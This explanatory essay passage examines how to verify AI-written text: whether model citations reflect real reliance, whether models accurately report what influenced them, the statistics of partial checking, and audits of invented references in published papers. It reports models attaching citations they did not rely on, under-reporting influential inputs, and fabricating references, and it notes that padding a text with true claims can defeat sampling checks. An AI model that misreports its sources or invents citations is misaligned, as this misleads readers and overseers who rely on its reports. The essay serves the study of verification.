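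Reinforcement learning didn't clearly improve the agents' citations. It had rewarded them mainly for correct final answers, and an agent that answered correctly but cited the wrong passage wasn't penalized. The study would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points or more, but could have missed a smaller one. The only clear difference was that R-Search did three points worse than the original model on RAGTruth. However, Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages, while the agents had learned to run their own searches, so they might cite differently in normal use.

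van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, offer a possible explanation for why a few words can move a citation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pairs of prompts with the same question, one with a document that answered it and one with an irrelevant document. Then they copied internal signals from one run into the other to see which of them changed the model's tendency to cite. One important signal depended on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer itself was not among the most decisive. They conclude that the decision to cite may run in parallel to the production of the answer, though they studied one small model, mostly on simple questions about single facts.

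These results are good evidence that citations are sensitive to matching words, but they don't establish that the original citations were false. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the Ledger article the first time, and changed its citation only because the input had changed. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that citing the cartoon passage could count as following instructions, since they had told the model to answer only from the passages, and after the planting the cartoon passage did contain the claim's words. They have not checked the cases by hand to see how often this applies.

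A citation that doesn't move is also weak evidence that the model relied on the source. A model could answer who played the Joker from its training, consistently cite the best-matching article, and pass the test every time without relying on the article. So the share of citations that are post-rationalised could be higher or lower than the share that move.

### Removing passages and rerunning the model

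The planting test concerns the citation. An engineer who still has the input and the model can investigate where the claim itself came from by removing passages from the input and running the model again.

ProvenAI, the system that Faizan and Alharthi built, does this for each retrieved passage in turn. Its influence score for a passage is

0.8 × (change in the words of the answer) + 0.2 × (change in the set of citations),

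where each change runs from 0 for identical to 1 for nothing in common. Combining this with the citations gives four labels:

| | Removing it changes the output more | Removing it changes the output less |
|---|---|---|
| **Cited** | used | hallucinated citation |
| **Not cited** | uncited influential | low influence |

Faizan and Alharthi illustrate the labels with a question: did the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood have the same nationality? The model answered correctly that both were American and cited exactly the two documents it should have. Only one of those two counted as used under the removal test, and seven documents that the answer never mentioned counted as influential. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that passages about other American film-makers had reinforced the answer.

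That example is weaker than it looks. The average influence score across the ten passages was 0.97 out of 1, so even the least influential passage must have scored at least 0.65. The "hallucinated" citation therefore had a large effect by the system's own measure, and got its label only because the cut-off depends on the median score for that question. An average this high also means that the answers before and after removing a passage had almost no words in common, although the question needs only a yes or no. The very small model may have reworded its answer each time.

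Comparing meaning would work better. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) applies a similar removal test to the steps in a model's written reasoning. The researchers rated how similar the old and new versions of a step were in meaning, and counted only clear cases of sameness or difference. They also switched off the model's randomness, so only the removal could change the result.

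The test can miss a passage's effect even when no other passage repeats the fact. Suppose the model gives "18" a probability of 90 per cent with the *Courier* story in its input and 60 per cent without it. If the model always chooses the most likely option, it will print "18" both times, so the engineer will see no change unless she can inspect the probabilities.

If two stories contained the same figure, she could remove both at once. But ten passages make 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations, so she can't try every combination for every sentence. Removing ten passages one at a time takes eleven runs per question, including the original. Faizan and Alharthi switched the removals off when they ran ProvenAI on 7,405 questions, which would otherwise have needed more than 81,000 runs. Their evidence on influence therefore comes from the worked example.

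### Changing a fact in the source

The engineer can learn more by editing the passages than by deleting them. She could change "18 per cent" to "31 per cent" in both newspaper stories. If the model then writes 31, it took the figure from the stories. If it still writes 18, the figure probably came from its training.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this on a large scale with six models of up to 14 billion parameters. They took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. Depending on the model, the new answer still gave the original number in 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of the cases the researchers could decide. Within one family of models, the rate was lowest for the smallest model and highest for the largest.

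These figures give some support to people who are content with a supporting source. The model followed its passages at least 84 per cent of the time, even when they were wrong. If the council knows that the *Courier* story was in the input and finds the figure in it, the model probably got the figure from its passages. The council has less reason to think the figure came from the *Courier* in particular, because the *Evening Post* was also in the input.

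The four larger models attached a citation to 89 to 100 per cent of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims they took from the passages. The presence of a citation therefore doesn't show which claims came from memory.

One difficulty with the test is that the rate depends on how far the false date is from the true one. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, one model kept to its memory in 4.6 per cent of cases, but when they moved them by 120 to 200 years, it did so in 16.3 per cent. The model may compare the passage with what it learned in training and reject dates that seem absurd. In that case, an ordinary answer depends on both the passage and the training, and can't be attributed to only one of them. Another difficulty is that in about a quarter of its records, the largest model reported the false date and said that the source seemed wrong.

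Abbas and colleagues also asked whether anyone could identify the claims that came from the model's memory without editing the passages and rerunning the model. They gave each method a score equal to its chance of picking out the claim from memory when given two randomly chosen claims, one from memory and one from the passages. Guessing scores 0.5.

- Checking whether a passage supported the claim scored 0.51 on average.
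- Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67.
- Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages scored 0.79 on average.

The researchers think removing passages did poorly because it measures how much a passage contributes to a claim rather than where the claim came from. If the model also learned the fact in training, removing the real source changes little.

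The automatic support check in Abbas and colleagues' experiment missed claims made from memory because it failed to notice that the cited passages contradicted them. The researchers had deleted the true value from every passage. In the model they examined most closely, none of the 35 memory claims cited a passage that contained its value, so a competent support check should have caught all 35. Abbas and colleagues instead explain the result by arguing that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. Their argument does hold for ordinary, unedited passages, where the sentence, passage and citation can be identical whether the model answered from memory or used the passage, so no support check could tell the difference.

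Even the best method wasn't good enough to use, because fewer than half of the claims it flagged had come from memory. Abbas and colleagues say that it detects whether a model could have produced a claim from memory, and that the model may still have taken the claim from a passage. Of 220 claims that one model could have answered without any passages, it followed a false passage in 191.

### Asking the model what it used

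Asking a model for its sources takes much less computation than running it eleven times. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (*Did the Model Use That?*, 2026) tested whether models report their sources accurately. They gave eleven leading models short factual questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told them to end each response with a line naming any information they had relied on.

To determine whether a suggestion had influenced an answer, they ran each model four more times without it. A suggestion counted as influential if the model adopted it but gave that answer at most once in the four reruns. It counted as not influential if the model rejected it or gave the same answer in at least three reruns. Their score averaged the share of influential suggestions that the model acknowledged and the share of non-influential ones that it correctly left out. A model that always or never acknowledges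 the suggestion scores 0.50.

The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine acknowledged only 1 to 31 per cent of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71 per cent, but it also credited 65 per cent of the suggestions that had made no difference, so its reports were little help in telling the two kinds apart. GPT-5.5 did better, acknowledging 55 per cent of influential suggestions and crediting 23 per cent of the others. Zhou and colleagues note that earlier experiments, including one by Yanda Chen and colleagues in 2025, had found similar omissions in models' written reasoning.

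Training can improve this. Zhou and colleagues reran four small open models to work out what had influenced each answer, corrected the final line to match, and trained the models on the corrected text. The models' scores on user suggestions rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. However, the training had to include several kinds of information. One model trained only on users' suggestions became worse at reporting its reliance on a software tool's output, dropping from 0.72 to 0.53. When the input contained two conflicting pieces of information, which is closer to the council's situation, the trained models scored only 0.75 to 0.79, or up to 0.82 with extra training on such pairs.

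In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) give other evidence that models can learn to report accurately on themselves. They trained models to make decisions for fictitious characters with particular preferences. With enough training, some models came to describe those preferences accurately, although nobody had trained them to describe anything. But a preference that governs many decisions differs from the source of one sentence, so this result offers only modest hope for the council.

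A trained model's report would be closer to a provenance record than to an after-the-fact check, because the model writes it along with the answer. Zhou and colleagues advise using such reports alongside reruns, not instead of them, in high-stakes settings. A report that the model relied on nothing could easily give a reader false confidence.

### When a supporting source is enough

Recovering reliance afterwards is therefore possible in part, expensive and uncertain. Does the council need it?

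Not if it only wants to know whether the 18 per cent figure is right, which the traffic office's data could settle. A post-rationalised citation can even be better evidence than a faithful one. If the model would have written "18 per cent" without seeing the *Courier*, the newspaper's agreement may be a second piece of evidence, whereas if the model copied the *Courier*, there is only one. (Both may still go back to the same press release, since the model could have met the figure in its training.)

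If the figure turns out to be wrong, how the council should fix it depends on where the model got it. If the model took it from the *Courier* story in the council's document store, deleting the story will stop the error. If the model learned it in training, the error may come back in another briefing even after the story is deleted.

Tracing the effects of a retraction also requires some knowledge of what each text relied on, but perhaps not much. When a food company finds a contaminated batch, it recalls every jar without working out which ones are harmful. The council could likewise list every briefing that had the bus company's figure in its input and review them all. This requires only a log of inputs, though the list would include briefings that the figure never affected. Searching the finished texts for "18 per cent" would miss the mayor's note, which says only that journeys became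 faster. It would also miss a briefing whose author left out a contrary report because the company's figure seemed to settle the matter. The log would miss only texts where the figure came from the model's training or from something a person added outside the system.

Selective search is a harder problem, because it can mislead someone who cares only about truth. Suppose a claim is false, and 20 independent studies have each had a 5 per cent chance of appearing to support it by accident. The probability that at least one does is

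1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

So a writer who has already decided what to say has a 64 per cent chance of finding a supporting study. With 100 studies, the chance is more than 99 per cent. The study is real and supports the sentence, so a checker who reads it will pass the citation.

How confident a checker should be in a claim depends on how the writer chose the supporting study, even when the sentence and the study are the same. Suppose the checker starts with even odds, and a study would support the claim 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 5 per cent of the time if it were false. If the writer picked one study in advance and reported whatever it found, a supporting result is 0.8 / 0.05 = 16 times as likely if the claim is true, and the checker should be 94 per cent confident. If the writer instead went through all 20 studies and cited one that agreed, they would almost certainly have found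 one if the claim were true, and would have found one 64 per cent of the time if it were false. The ratio is then only about 1.6, and the checker should be about 61 per cent confident.

A tool that adds citations to a finished draft searches in the second way, because it looks for a document that supports the sentence. A checker does the same when she types the claim into a search engine and stops at the first source that confirms it. To correct for this, she needs a record of the source the writer relied on and of the other search results, including those that the writer or the model passed over. If she learned that 19 of the 20 studies had failed to support the claim, she could be almost certain that it was false.

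She could also find this out herself by looking for every study on the question, as Greenberg did for β amyloid. That works well if the researchers published the other 19 studies and somebody has time to read them.

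## What a partial check proves as the output grows

Suppose the checker picks five of the council briefing's forty claims at random and finds them all correct. How confident should she be that the whole briefing is sound?

Bańka and Chudziak use a small model to work out what a partial check proves. A text has n claims. It is either reliable, meaning every claim is supported, or unreliable, meaning f of its claims are false or unsupported. The checker examines b claims at random, never misjudges a claim she examines, and passes the text if she finds nothing wrong. A reliable text therefore always passes, and an unreliable one passes only if she picks none of its bad claims.

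### The chance that a bad text passes

Write C(n, b) for the number of ways to choose b claims from n. To miss every bad claim, the checker must choose all b from the n − f good ones, which she can do in C(n − f, b) ways. Every choice is equally likely, so the chance that an unreliable text passes is

q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b).

If a reader checks five randomly chosen claims in a ten-claim summary with two bad claims, the first bad claim is among the five unchecked ones with probability 5/10. If it is, the second is among the other four with probability 4/9. The probability q that she misses both is therefore 5/10 × 4/9, or 22 per cent. If she checks five claims in an eighty-claim report that also has two bad ones, q rises to 75/80 × 74/79, or 88 per cent.

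The checker wants to know something slightly different, which is how likely a text is to be reliable once it has passed. Bańka and Chudziak call this the *predictive value of a pass*. If p is the probability that the text was reliable before anyone checked it, Bayes' rule gives

predictive value = p / (p + (1 − p)q).

Suppose a checker tests five claims in each of 200 texts, half of which are reliable (p = 0.5). With ten claims per text, all 100 reliable texts pass, along with about 22 unreliable ones, so 82 per cent of the texts that pass are reliable. With eighty claims per text, about 88 unreliable texts pass, and the figure falls to 53 per cent, which is three percentage points higher than it would be without any checks.

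The table applies the formulas to texts of four lengths, each with two bad claims if it is unreliable.

| Claims in the text | Chance that an unreliable text passes 5 checks | Predictive value of a pass | Checks needed for a predictive value of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 |
| 20 | 55% | 64% | 10 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 20 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 |

The council's briefing is in the third row. The predictive value falls because the checker still draws only five claims from a longer text, and the extra good claims make it less likely to draw a bad one. One claim in five is bad in the ten-claim summary, but only one in forty in the eighty-claim report. Reliable texts pass at any length, so as the pass rate of unreliable texts approaches theirs, a pass becomes weaker evidence that a text is reliable.

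The overall pass rate rises from 61 to 94 per cent, so a manager who watched only that number would think the texts were getting better. Bańka and Chudziak call this effect "true-claim padding". A writer could exploit it by surrounding two doubtful claims with seventy true ones, such as street names and meeting dates.

The predictive value of a pass resembles a measure from earlier work on health surveys. Health programmes often classify districts as doing well or badly from small samples, and *New tools for evaluating LQAS survey designs* (Hund, 2014) provides software for calculating the predictive value of such a classification.

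### How many checks are enough

To keep the predictive value at 80 per cent, the checker has to examine half the claims, however long the text is. She then has about an even chance of missing each of the two bad claims, so she misses both about a quarter of the time, and the predictive value is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, she has to check 7 claims out of 10, or 53 out of 80.

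For long texts, Bańka and Chudziak also give the approximation b ≈ (n/f) log(1/q₀), where q₀ is the chance of a bad pass that the checker will tolerate. The work grows in proportion to length, but the approximation is accurate only when she checks a small part of the text. For eighty claims and a q₀ of 25 per cent, it gives 55 checks, but 40 are enough.

Whether 80 per cent is good enough depends on what the council stands to gain and lose. Let V be the value of accepting a reliable text and L the loss from accepting an unreliable one. Accepting is worthwhile if the predictive value is at least

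L / (V + L).

With V = 1 and L = 4, the threshold is 4/5, or 80 per cent. After five clean checks, the council should accept the ten-claim summary, which is above the threshold at 82 per cent, and refuse the eighty-claim report, which is below it at 53 per cent. It could accept the report after 40 clean checks. Graduate students in the TROVE study needed about six minutes per sentence to trace sources, and at that rate the 40 checks would take about four hours. If the council wants to establish reliance and each check means running the model eleven times, the 40 checks would take 440 runs.

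The answer also depends on p, which Bańka and Chudziak set at 50 per cent for illustration. Suppose the council knows from experience that 90 per cent of its reports are reliable. An eighty-claim report is then above the threshold before anyone checks it, and five clean checks raise its predictive value by only one point, to 91 per cent.

The rule also treats V and L as fixed while the text grows. An eighty-claim report may be worth more than a ten-claim summary. If it is worth eight times as much but does no more harm when it is unreliable, the threshold drops to 4/12, and the council should accept the report without checking it. Fixed values suit texts where one bad claim can do the damage whatever the rest says, such as a report with an 18 per cent figure that somebody uses to justify new bus lanes.

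### The experiments

Bańka and Chudziak tested the model on two public collections of claims: FEVER, which uses evidence from text, and FEVEROUS, which also uses tables. Each claim is labelled as supported by the evidence, refuted by it or impossible to settle from it. For each combination of length, errors and checks, the researchers assembled 1,000 reliable and 1,000 unreliable documents from these claims and simulated 20 partial checks of each document.

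On FEVEROUS, with five claims checked per document and two bad claims in each unreliable document, the share of unreliable documents that passed rose from 22 per cent at ten claims to 88 per cent at eighty. The predictive value of a pass fell from 82 to 53 per cent. FEVER gave almost identical figures. When unreliable documents had five bad claims, 0.3 per cent of them passed at ten claims and 72 per cent at eighty. Checking ten claims instead of three raised the predictive value from 55 to 67 per cent when documents had eighty claims and unreliable ones had five bad claims.

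The results were almost certain to come out as they did, because the researchers decided how many bad claims each document contained, drew the claims to check at random and used the collection's own labels as the checker's verdicts. The content of the claims had no effect. The experiments confirm that the formula is right for random draws, but they don't show whether errors in real AI-generated reports are spread in this way. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that they tested neither real generated documents nor real checkers, and that in practice some claims matter more than others and errors may come in groups.

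### A checker who misses errors

Vets face the same problem when they test part of a herd to decide whether all of it is free of disease. Their blood tests sometimes miss an infected animal. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, lists methods that account for this, including one that starts, like Bańka and Chudziak's, from a prior probability that the population is healthy. Ignoring a test's mistakes makes a sampling plan look safer than it is, as *Adapting Lot Quality Assurance Sampling to accommodate imperfect diagnostic tests* found when planning a survey of COVID-19 antibodies among health workers in Haiti.

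The same correction works for text, although the figures that follow are new arithmetic and not Bańka and Chudziak's. Suppose the checker catches 70 per cent of the bad claims she examines and never objects to a good one. She checks 40 claims in an eighty-claim report that has two bad ones. There are three ways for it to pass:

- Both bad claims are in the unchecked half (probability 0.247).
- She examines one of them (0.506) and misses it (0.3).
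- She examines both (0.247) and misses both (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09).

So q = 0.247 + 0.506 × 0.3 + 0.247 × 0.09 ≈ 0.42. With p at 50 per cent, the predictive value is about 70 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a perfect checker. To get back to 80 per cent, she has to check 57 claims. If she checks all eighty, q falls to 0.09 and the predictive value rises to about 92 per cent, the most she can achieve by going through the text once. If the council needs 95 per cent, she must check more carefully or find a colleague who misses different errors.

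False alarms can also make a full check reject reliable reports. If the checker wrongly objects to 2 per cent of good claims, a report with eighty good claims has a 0.98⁸⁰, or about 20 per cent, chance of passing. Stevenson describes a remedy from animal testing, which is to tolerate a certain number of positive results before calling a population diseased. The council would probably do better to have someone recheck each flagged claim.

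### Measuring the system instead

Defenders of sampling can reasonably object that a longer text should contain more errors, whereas the model holds the number fixed. If the language model gets one claim in five wrong, a ten-claim summary will have two bad claims and an eighty-claim report sixteen. Bańka and Chudziak also tested this case, and the predictive value of five clean checks fell only from 82 per cent for the summary to 76 per cent for the report. At that error rate it can't fall below 75 per cent at any length, because the chance of drawing five good claims never exceeds 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent.

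The reply is weaker for better systems. Suppose an unreliable text has one bad claim in twenty, so that a text of 40 claims has two bad ones and a text of 80 has four. Five clean checks then have a predictive value of 57 per cent at both lengths, so length hardly matters, but the checks are weak evidence even for the shorter text. As models improve and errors become rarer, a few clean checks become less useful for telling a good text from a slightly bad one.

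Sampling does much better with a whole collection. Suppose the council's system has written 1,000 reports of eighty claims each, or 80,000 claims, and the council wants to know what share of them are wrong. In October 2002 the polling firm Environics asked 400 adults in Ontario how they would vote. According to *Margins of Error in Opinion Polls*, it put the margin of error at about five percentage points, 19 times out of 20. A random sample of 400 claims is as precise, since

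1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) ≈ 0.049.

The size of the collection doesn't appear in this formula. iSixSigma's *Margin of error made simple* (2020) also gives five points for a sample of 400 and notes that the size of the population doesn't matter. (It does if the sample takes in a large part of the population, but then the estimate only gets better.)

Five points is also the worst case. *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, explains that the margin is largest when the true figure is 50 per cent. If about 5 per cent of the claims are wrong, the margin is closer to two points. The guide adds that the calculation applies only when every member of the population had a known chance of selection, so the council can't apply it to 400 claims from reports that people happened to complain about.

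If the checker finds no errors in n randomly chosen claims, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this *rule of three* to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 300 claims, the upper limit is 1 per cent, because if 1 per cent of claims were wrong, she would draw 300 good ones in a row with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which recommends the rule for drug trials, cautions that finding no cases doesn't prove there are none, and that readers need to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the checker catches only 70 per cent of errors, the upper limit after 300 clean results rises to about 1.4 per cent.

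At six minutes per claim, checking 300 claims takes 30 hours, while checking half the claims in every report would take 4,000 hours. If the system writes ten times as many reports next year, a random sample of 300 claims will still be enough to estimate the system's error rate.

Suppose the true rate is 1 per cent, which means 800 bad claims. If each is in a different report, 800 of the 1,000 reports contain an error. If they are all together, every claim in ten reports is wrong and the other 990 reports have no errors. If the errors are spread at random, about 55 per cent of the reports have at least one. The error rate is the same in all three cases, so the mayor can't use it to tell whether the report on her desk is one of the bad ones. The council can use the rate to decide whether to keep the system, but it isn't enough to decide whether to spend a million pounds based on one report.

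A survey of the collection can help with a single report indirectly, by providing an estimate of p. If the council checks every claim in 100 randomly chosen reports and finds 90 of them reliable, it can put p at about 90 per cent, give or take six points. This takes the same amount of work however many reports there are. The estimate holds only while the system stays the same, so if the provider replaces the model, the council has to repeat the survey.

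### Lamps, lots and averages

Engineers at the Bell telephone companies had to separate these aims a century ago. In an early account, *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) wanted to keep defective goods from reaching the buyer at the least expense. In *acceptance sampling*, an inspector accepts a batch of goods, called a lot, if a random sample from it contains no more than an agreed number of defects. Otherwise, in their procedure, somebody inspects every remaining piece and corrects or replaces the bad ones. NIST, the US standards institute, stresses in *What is Acceptance Sampling?* that the aim is to decide whether a lot is acceptable, not to estimate its quality. It gives the example of bullets, which can't all be tested because testing destroys them.

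Dodge and Romig (1941) acknowledge in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* that a buyer who samples cannot be sure that every piece is good, and that for vital characteristics it may be better to inspect everything. A buyer who samples can choose between two kinds of protection. "Lot quality protection" applies to each lot, and in their tables a lot that is as bad as a stated limit has a 10 per cent chance of being accepted. "Average quality protection" limits the average share of defects in everything that leaves inspection, though individual lots may be better or worse than that average.

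In one of their examples, a lot has 1,000 pieces and the limit is 3 per cent defective. The buyer can accept the lot if a sample of 75 has no defects. For the same protection against a lot with only two defects, she would have to inspect 684 pieces, according to the formula for q. Similarly, a council that accepts a report in which up to 3 per cent of claims are wrong needs far less checking than one that wants no errors.

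An inspector can apply the 3 per cent limit with less work if she takes a larger sample and allows some defects. Suppose lots usually have 0.45 per cent defective. If she takes 75 pieces and allows no defects, 29 per cent of lots go for full inspection, and she inspects 340 pieces per lot on average. If she takes 170 pieces and allows up to two defects, only 4 per cent of lots go for full inspection, and the average falls to 205.

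Average protection can be surprisingly cheap. Suppose the council checks five claims in every eighty-claim report and, if it finds an error, checks the whole report and corrects it. If each claim is wrong with probability r, independently of the others, the average error rate in the reports it releases is

r × (1 − r)⁵ × 75/80.

This average peaks at 6.3 per cent, when r is one in six. If the model gets worse than that, more reports fail the first check and the council corrects them. But if r is 2.5 per cent, the policy lowers the average only to 2.1 per cent. As Hald (1978) points out in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, a limit on average quality does not set a standard for individual lots.

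In 1943, the statistician Alexander Mood showed a result that is more of a problem for partial checks. When every piece has the same fixed chance of being defective, the number of defects in a sample carries no information about the uninspected pieces. The sample carries information about the whole lot only because the lot includes the sample. Barnett (1991) explains this result in *The Validity of Sampling Theory* while correcting two writers who had misread it.

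Suppose each claim in an eighty-claim report has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the rest. If a checker examines five claims and finds them correct, the probability that the other seventy-five are all correct is 0.98⁷⁵, or 22 per cent, the same as before she checked.

In Bańka and Chudziak's model, some texts are flawless and others aren't, and a clean sample is evidence that the checker has a flawless one. The value of a partial check therefore depends on how much texts from the same system differ in quality. Hald reports that factory lots usually do differ, and that every process eventually goes wrong for a while and produces much worse lots. In his account, the main reason to inspect a generally good process is to catch those bad lots.

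AI-generated reports probably differ in error rate too, if only because a search sometimes fails and leaves the model with nothing to work from. If half the reports have an error rate of 1 per cent and half have 20 per cent, five clean checks lower the expected error rate among the unchecked claims from 10.5 to 5.9 per cent. Five checks are a decent way to detect a report with many errors, but they are poor evidence that a mostly accurate report has none.

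### Checking where errors are likely

The checker can choose the claims most likely to be wrong, just as vets often test the animals most likely to be ill. Stevenson calls this risk-based sampling. Suppose 20 of the report's 80 claims contain figures, and she is sure that any bad claims will be among them. Ten checks of those 20 give a predictive value of 81 per cent, whereas ten random checks of all 80 give 57 per cent. Padding the report with street names doesn't affect her check either, because she can ignore them.

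But this depends on her being right about where the errors are. If there is a one in five chance that both bad claims are somewhere else, the same ten checks give only 72 per cent, and checking all 20 figures gives no more than 83 per cent. She also can't treat the error rate among these figures as the rate for the whole report. Two bad figures out of 20 is 10 per cent, but the rate for the whole report might be 2.5 per cent.

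Errors that come in groups can make sampling either worse or better. It is convenient to choose a few reports and check many claims in each, but claims in the same report tend to be right or wrong together, so each extra one adds less information. Stevenson measures the loss by the *design effect*,

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of items checked in each group and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between groups. In his example, an aid project asks every household in a sample of villages whether it still uses a donated stove. With 75 households per village and a ρ of 0.2, D is 15.8, so a whole village tells the project about as much as five households chosen independently. Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling*, work out larger samples to allow for this, using checks on the data that community health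 workers collect in Rwanda.

If the council checked ten claims from each of 40 reports, those 400 claims would, with the same ρ, be about as informative as 143 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow from five points to eight. The danger is greater if the errors are concentrated in a few very bad reports. Suppose ten of the 1,000 reports are wrong throughout. A checker who draws 300 claims from the whole collection has a 5 per cent chance of missing all ten, but if she takes ten claims from each of 30 reports, that chance rises to 74 per cent.

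Within a single report, errors can be easier for her to find when they are grouped by source. Suppose the report draws ten claims from each of eight sources, and all ten claims from one source are wrong. Eight random checks would miss the problem 33 per cent of the time, but checking one claim from each source would always find it. To do that, she has to know which claims came from which source, and a council that kept no record would have to reconstruct those links before it could choose what to check.

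## How well people check AI-written text

In these calculations, the checker catches either every error she examines or 70 per cent of them, and the 70 per cent figure is invented. How many errors real people catch depends heavily on the kind of error. A reference to a work that doesn't exist ought to be the easiest to catch, because the checker doesn't have to follow an argument and can just search for the title to see whether the work turns up.

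Language models can produce a plausible author, title and journal as readily as any other text. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, describe an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental-health disorders and invented nearly 20 per cent of the 176 references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) also finds invented references in the output of newer systems that can search the web.

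### References that do not exist

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three language-processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Software extracted about 742,000 references, searched databases for their titles, and flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. The researchers then checked those papers by hand, stopping at the first invented reference in each. They counted a reference as invented if they could find no such work, or if the closest match differed in at least two details, such as the title and the authors. They found invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The true number is probably higher, because the software mainly checked references to work from these conferences or from one preprint site.

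GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection tools, scanned most of the papers accepted for the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Its staff confirmed that 100 references were invented, and *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) then classified them. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper, yet they missed a reference that gave its author as "Firstname Lastname".

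*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) audited papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. Naddaf and Quill, writing for *Nature*, took a random sample of publications from 2025 by five large publishers. A checking company's software ranked them by how suspicious they looked, and *Nature*'s reporters checked the top 100 by hand. They confirmed an invalid reference in 65, found that 22 were false alarms and couldn't settle the other 13.

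| Papers | Counted by | Examined | With an invented reference | Time from publication to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-processing conferences, 2024–25 | Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 | 295 (1.7%) | up to two years |
| NeurIPS, 2025 | GPTZero, as reported by Ansari | 4,841 | 53 (1.1%) | about two months |
| PubMed Central, 2023 to February 2026 | Topaz and colleagues | 2,471,758 | 2,810 (0.11%) | about three months to three years |
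| Five publishers, 2025 | Naddaf and Quill | about 4,000 | at least 65 (1.6%) | about three to fifteen months |

Invented references are quickly becoming more common. In the medical audit, one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing-education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

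The number of invented references is much less certain. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many references had no traceable title before chatbots became common, and treated the excess since then as invented. It estimates nearly 147,000 invented references in 2025 across four large collections. In PubMed Central, it estimates that 0.27 per cent of references were invented in August 2025, or roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers at about 51 references per paper. Topaz and colleagues found 51 per 10,000 papers in much the same archive in the last quarter of 2025.

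Part of this roughly 27-fold gap probably comes from differences in what the studies measured. Topaz and colleagues checked only references that had a PubMed number, and many made-up references may not have one. The excess that Zhao and colleagues measured may include some real works that are missing from the databases. Both studies find that the steepest rise began in mid-2024.

Three reviewers independently checked 500 entries from the medical audit and found that 91 per cent of the references flagged as invented in the audit really were. Their agreement scored 0.71 on a scale from chance (0) to perfect (1). Topaz and colleagues explain this as agreement in about seven cases out of ten, which understates it. If each reviewer called 91 per cent of the entries invented, two of them would agree 84 per cent of the time by chance (0.91² + 0.09²), and a score of 0.71 would mean they agreed about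 95 per cent of the time. The check couldn't show how many invented references the audit had missed.

The audit also could not determine the cause, as Practical Neurology notes. Some of the references may come from deliberate fraud or from businesses that sell fake papers.

### What reviewers missed and outsiders found

These counts support both sides of the argument about finding evidence later. Outsiders found thousands of errors using only the finished papers and public databases, but the authors and whoever reviewed the papers had missed all of them.

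Zhao and colleagues matched 2,241 preprints (papers posted before review) containing untraceable references to the versions that journals later published. They estimate that 85 per cent of the invented references remained in the published versions. The head of the company that worked with *Nature* told Naddaf and Quill that his software, which he sells, flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published papers. The two findings are compatible, because journals may reject many of the worst submissions while rarely correcting the reference lists of the papers they accept. One journal editor who checked for fake references rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of them.

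Most reviewers have little reason to check for invented references. The median conference paper that Sakai and colleagues examined has 39 references. At a minute each, a reviewer would spend 39 minutes on a paper's list, and in 2025 she would have had to check about 39 lists, or 25 hours' work, to find one with an invented reference. About two-thirds of the affected papers had only one or two suspicious references among proper ones. Sakai and colleagues point out that a reviewer is likely to notice an invented reference only if she knows the literature on that topic well.

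Ansari suggests that familiar names and working links also reassure reviewers. Some references give a real identification number, so the link opens a real paper, but one with a different title and authors. His explanation is plausible, but he inferred it from the references and didn't observe any reviewers.

Sometimes an error is found by the one person likely to recognise it. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, received an automatic alert that a dental journal had cited him. The reference's title resembled that of one of his preprints, but it gave the wrong journal and a link that didn't lead to the preprint. He reported it publicly in January 2026, and by March the journal had corrected it. One of the paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had helped find references, and that the authors had independently reviewed and verified all of them.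 He said the corrupted one had slipped in during drafting.

In that case, there was a real preprint to cite instead, but Ansari classed 66 of the 100 NeurIPS references as complete inventions. A checker who finds one learns that the citation is false, but not what the claim is based on, if anything.

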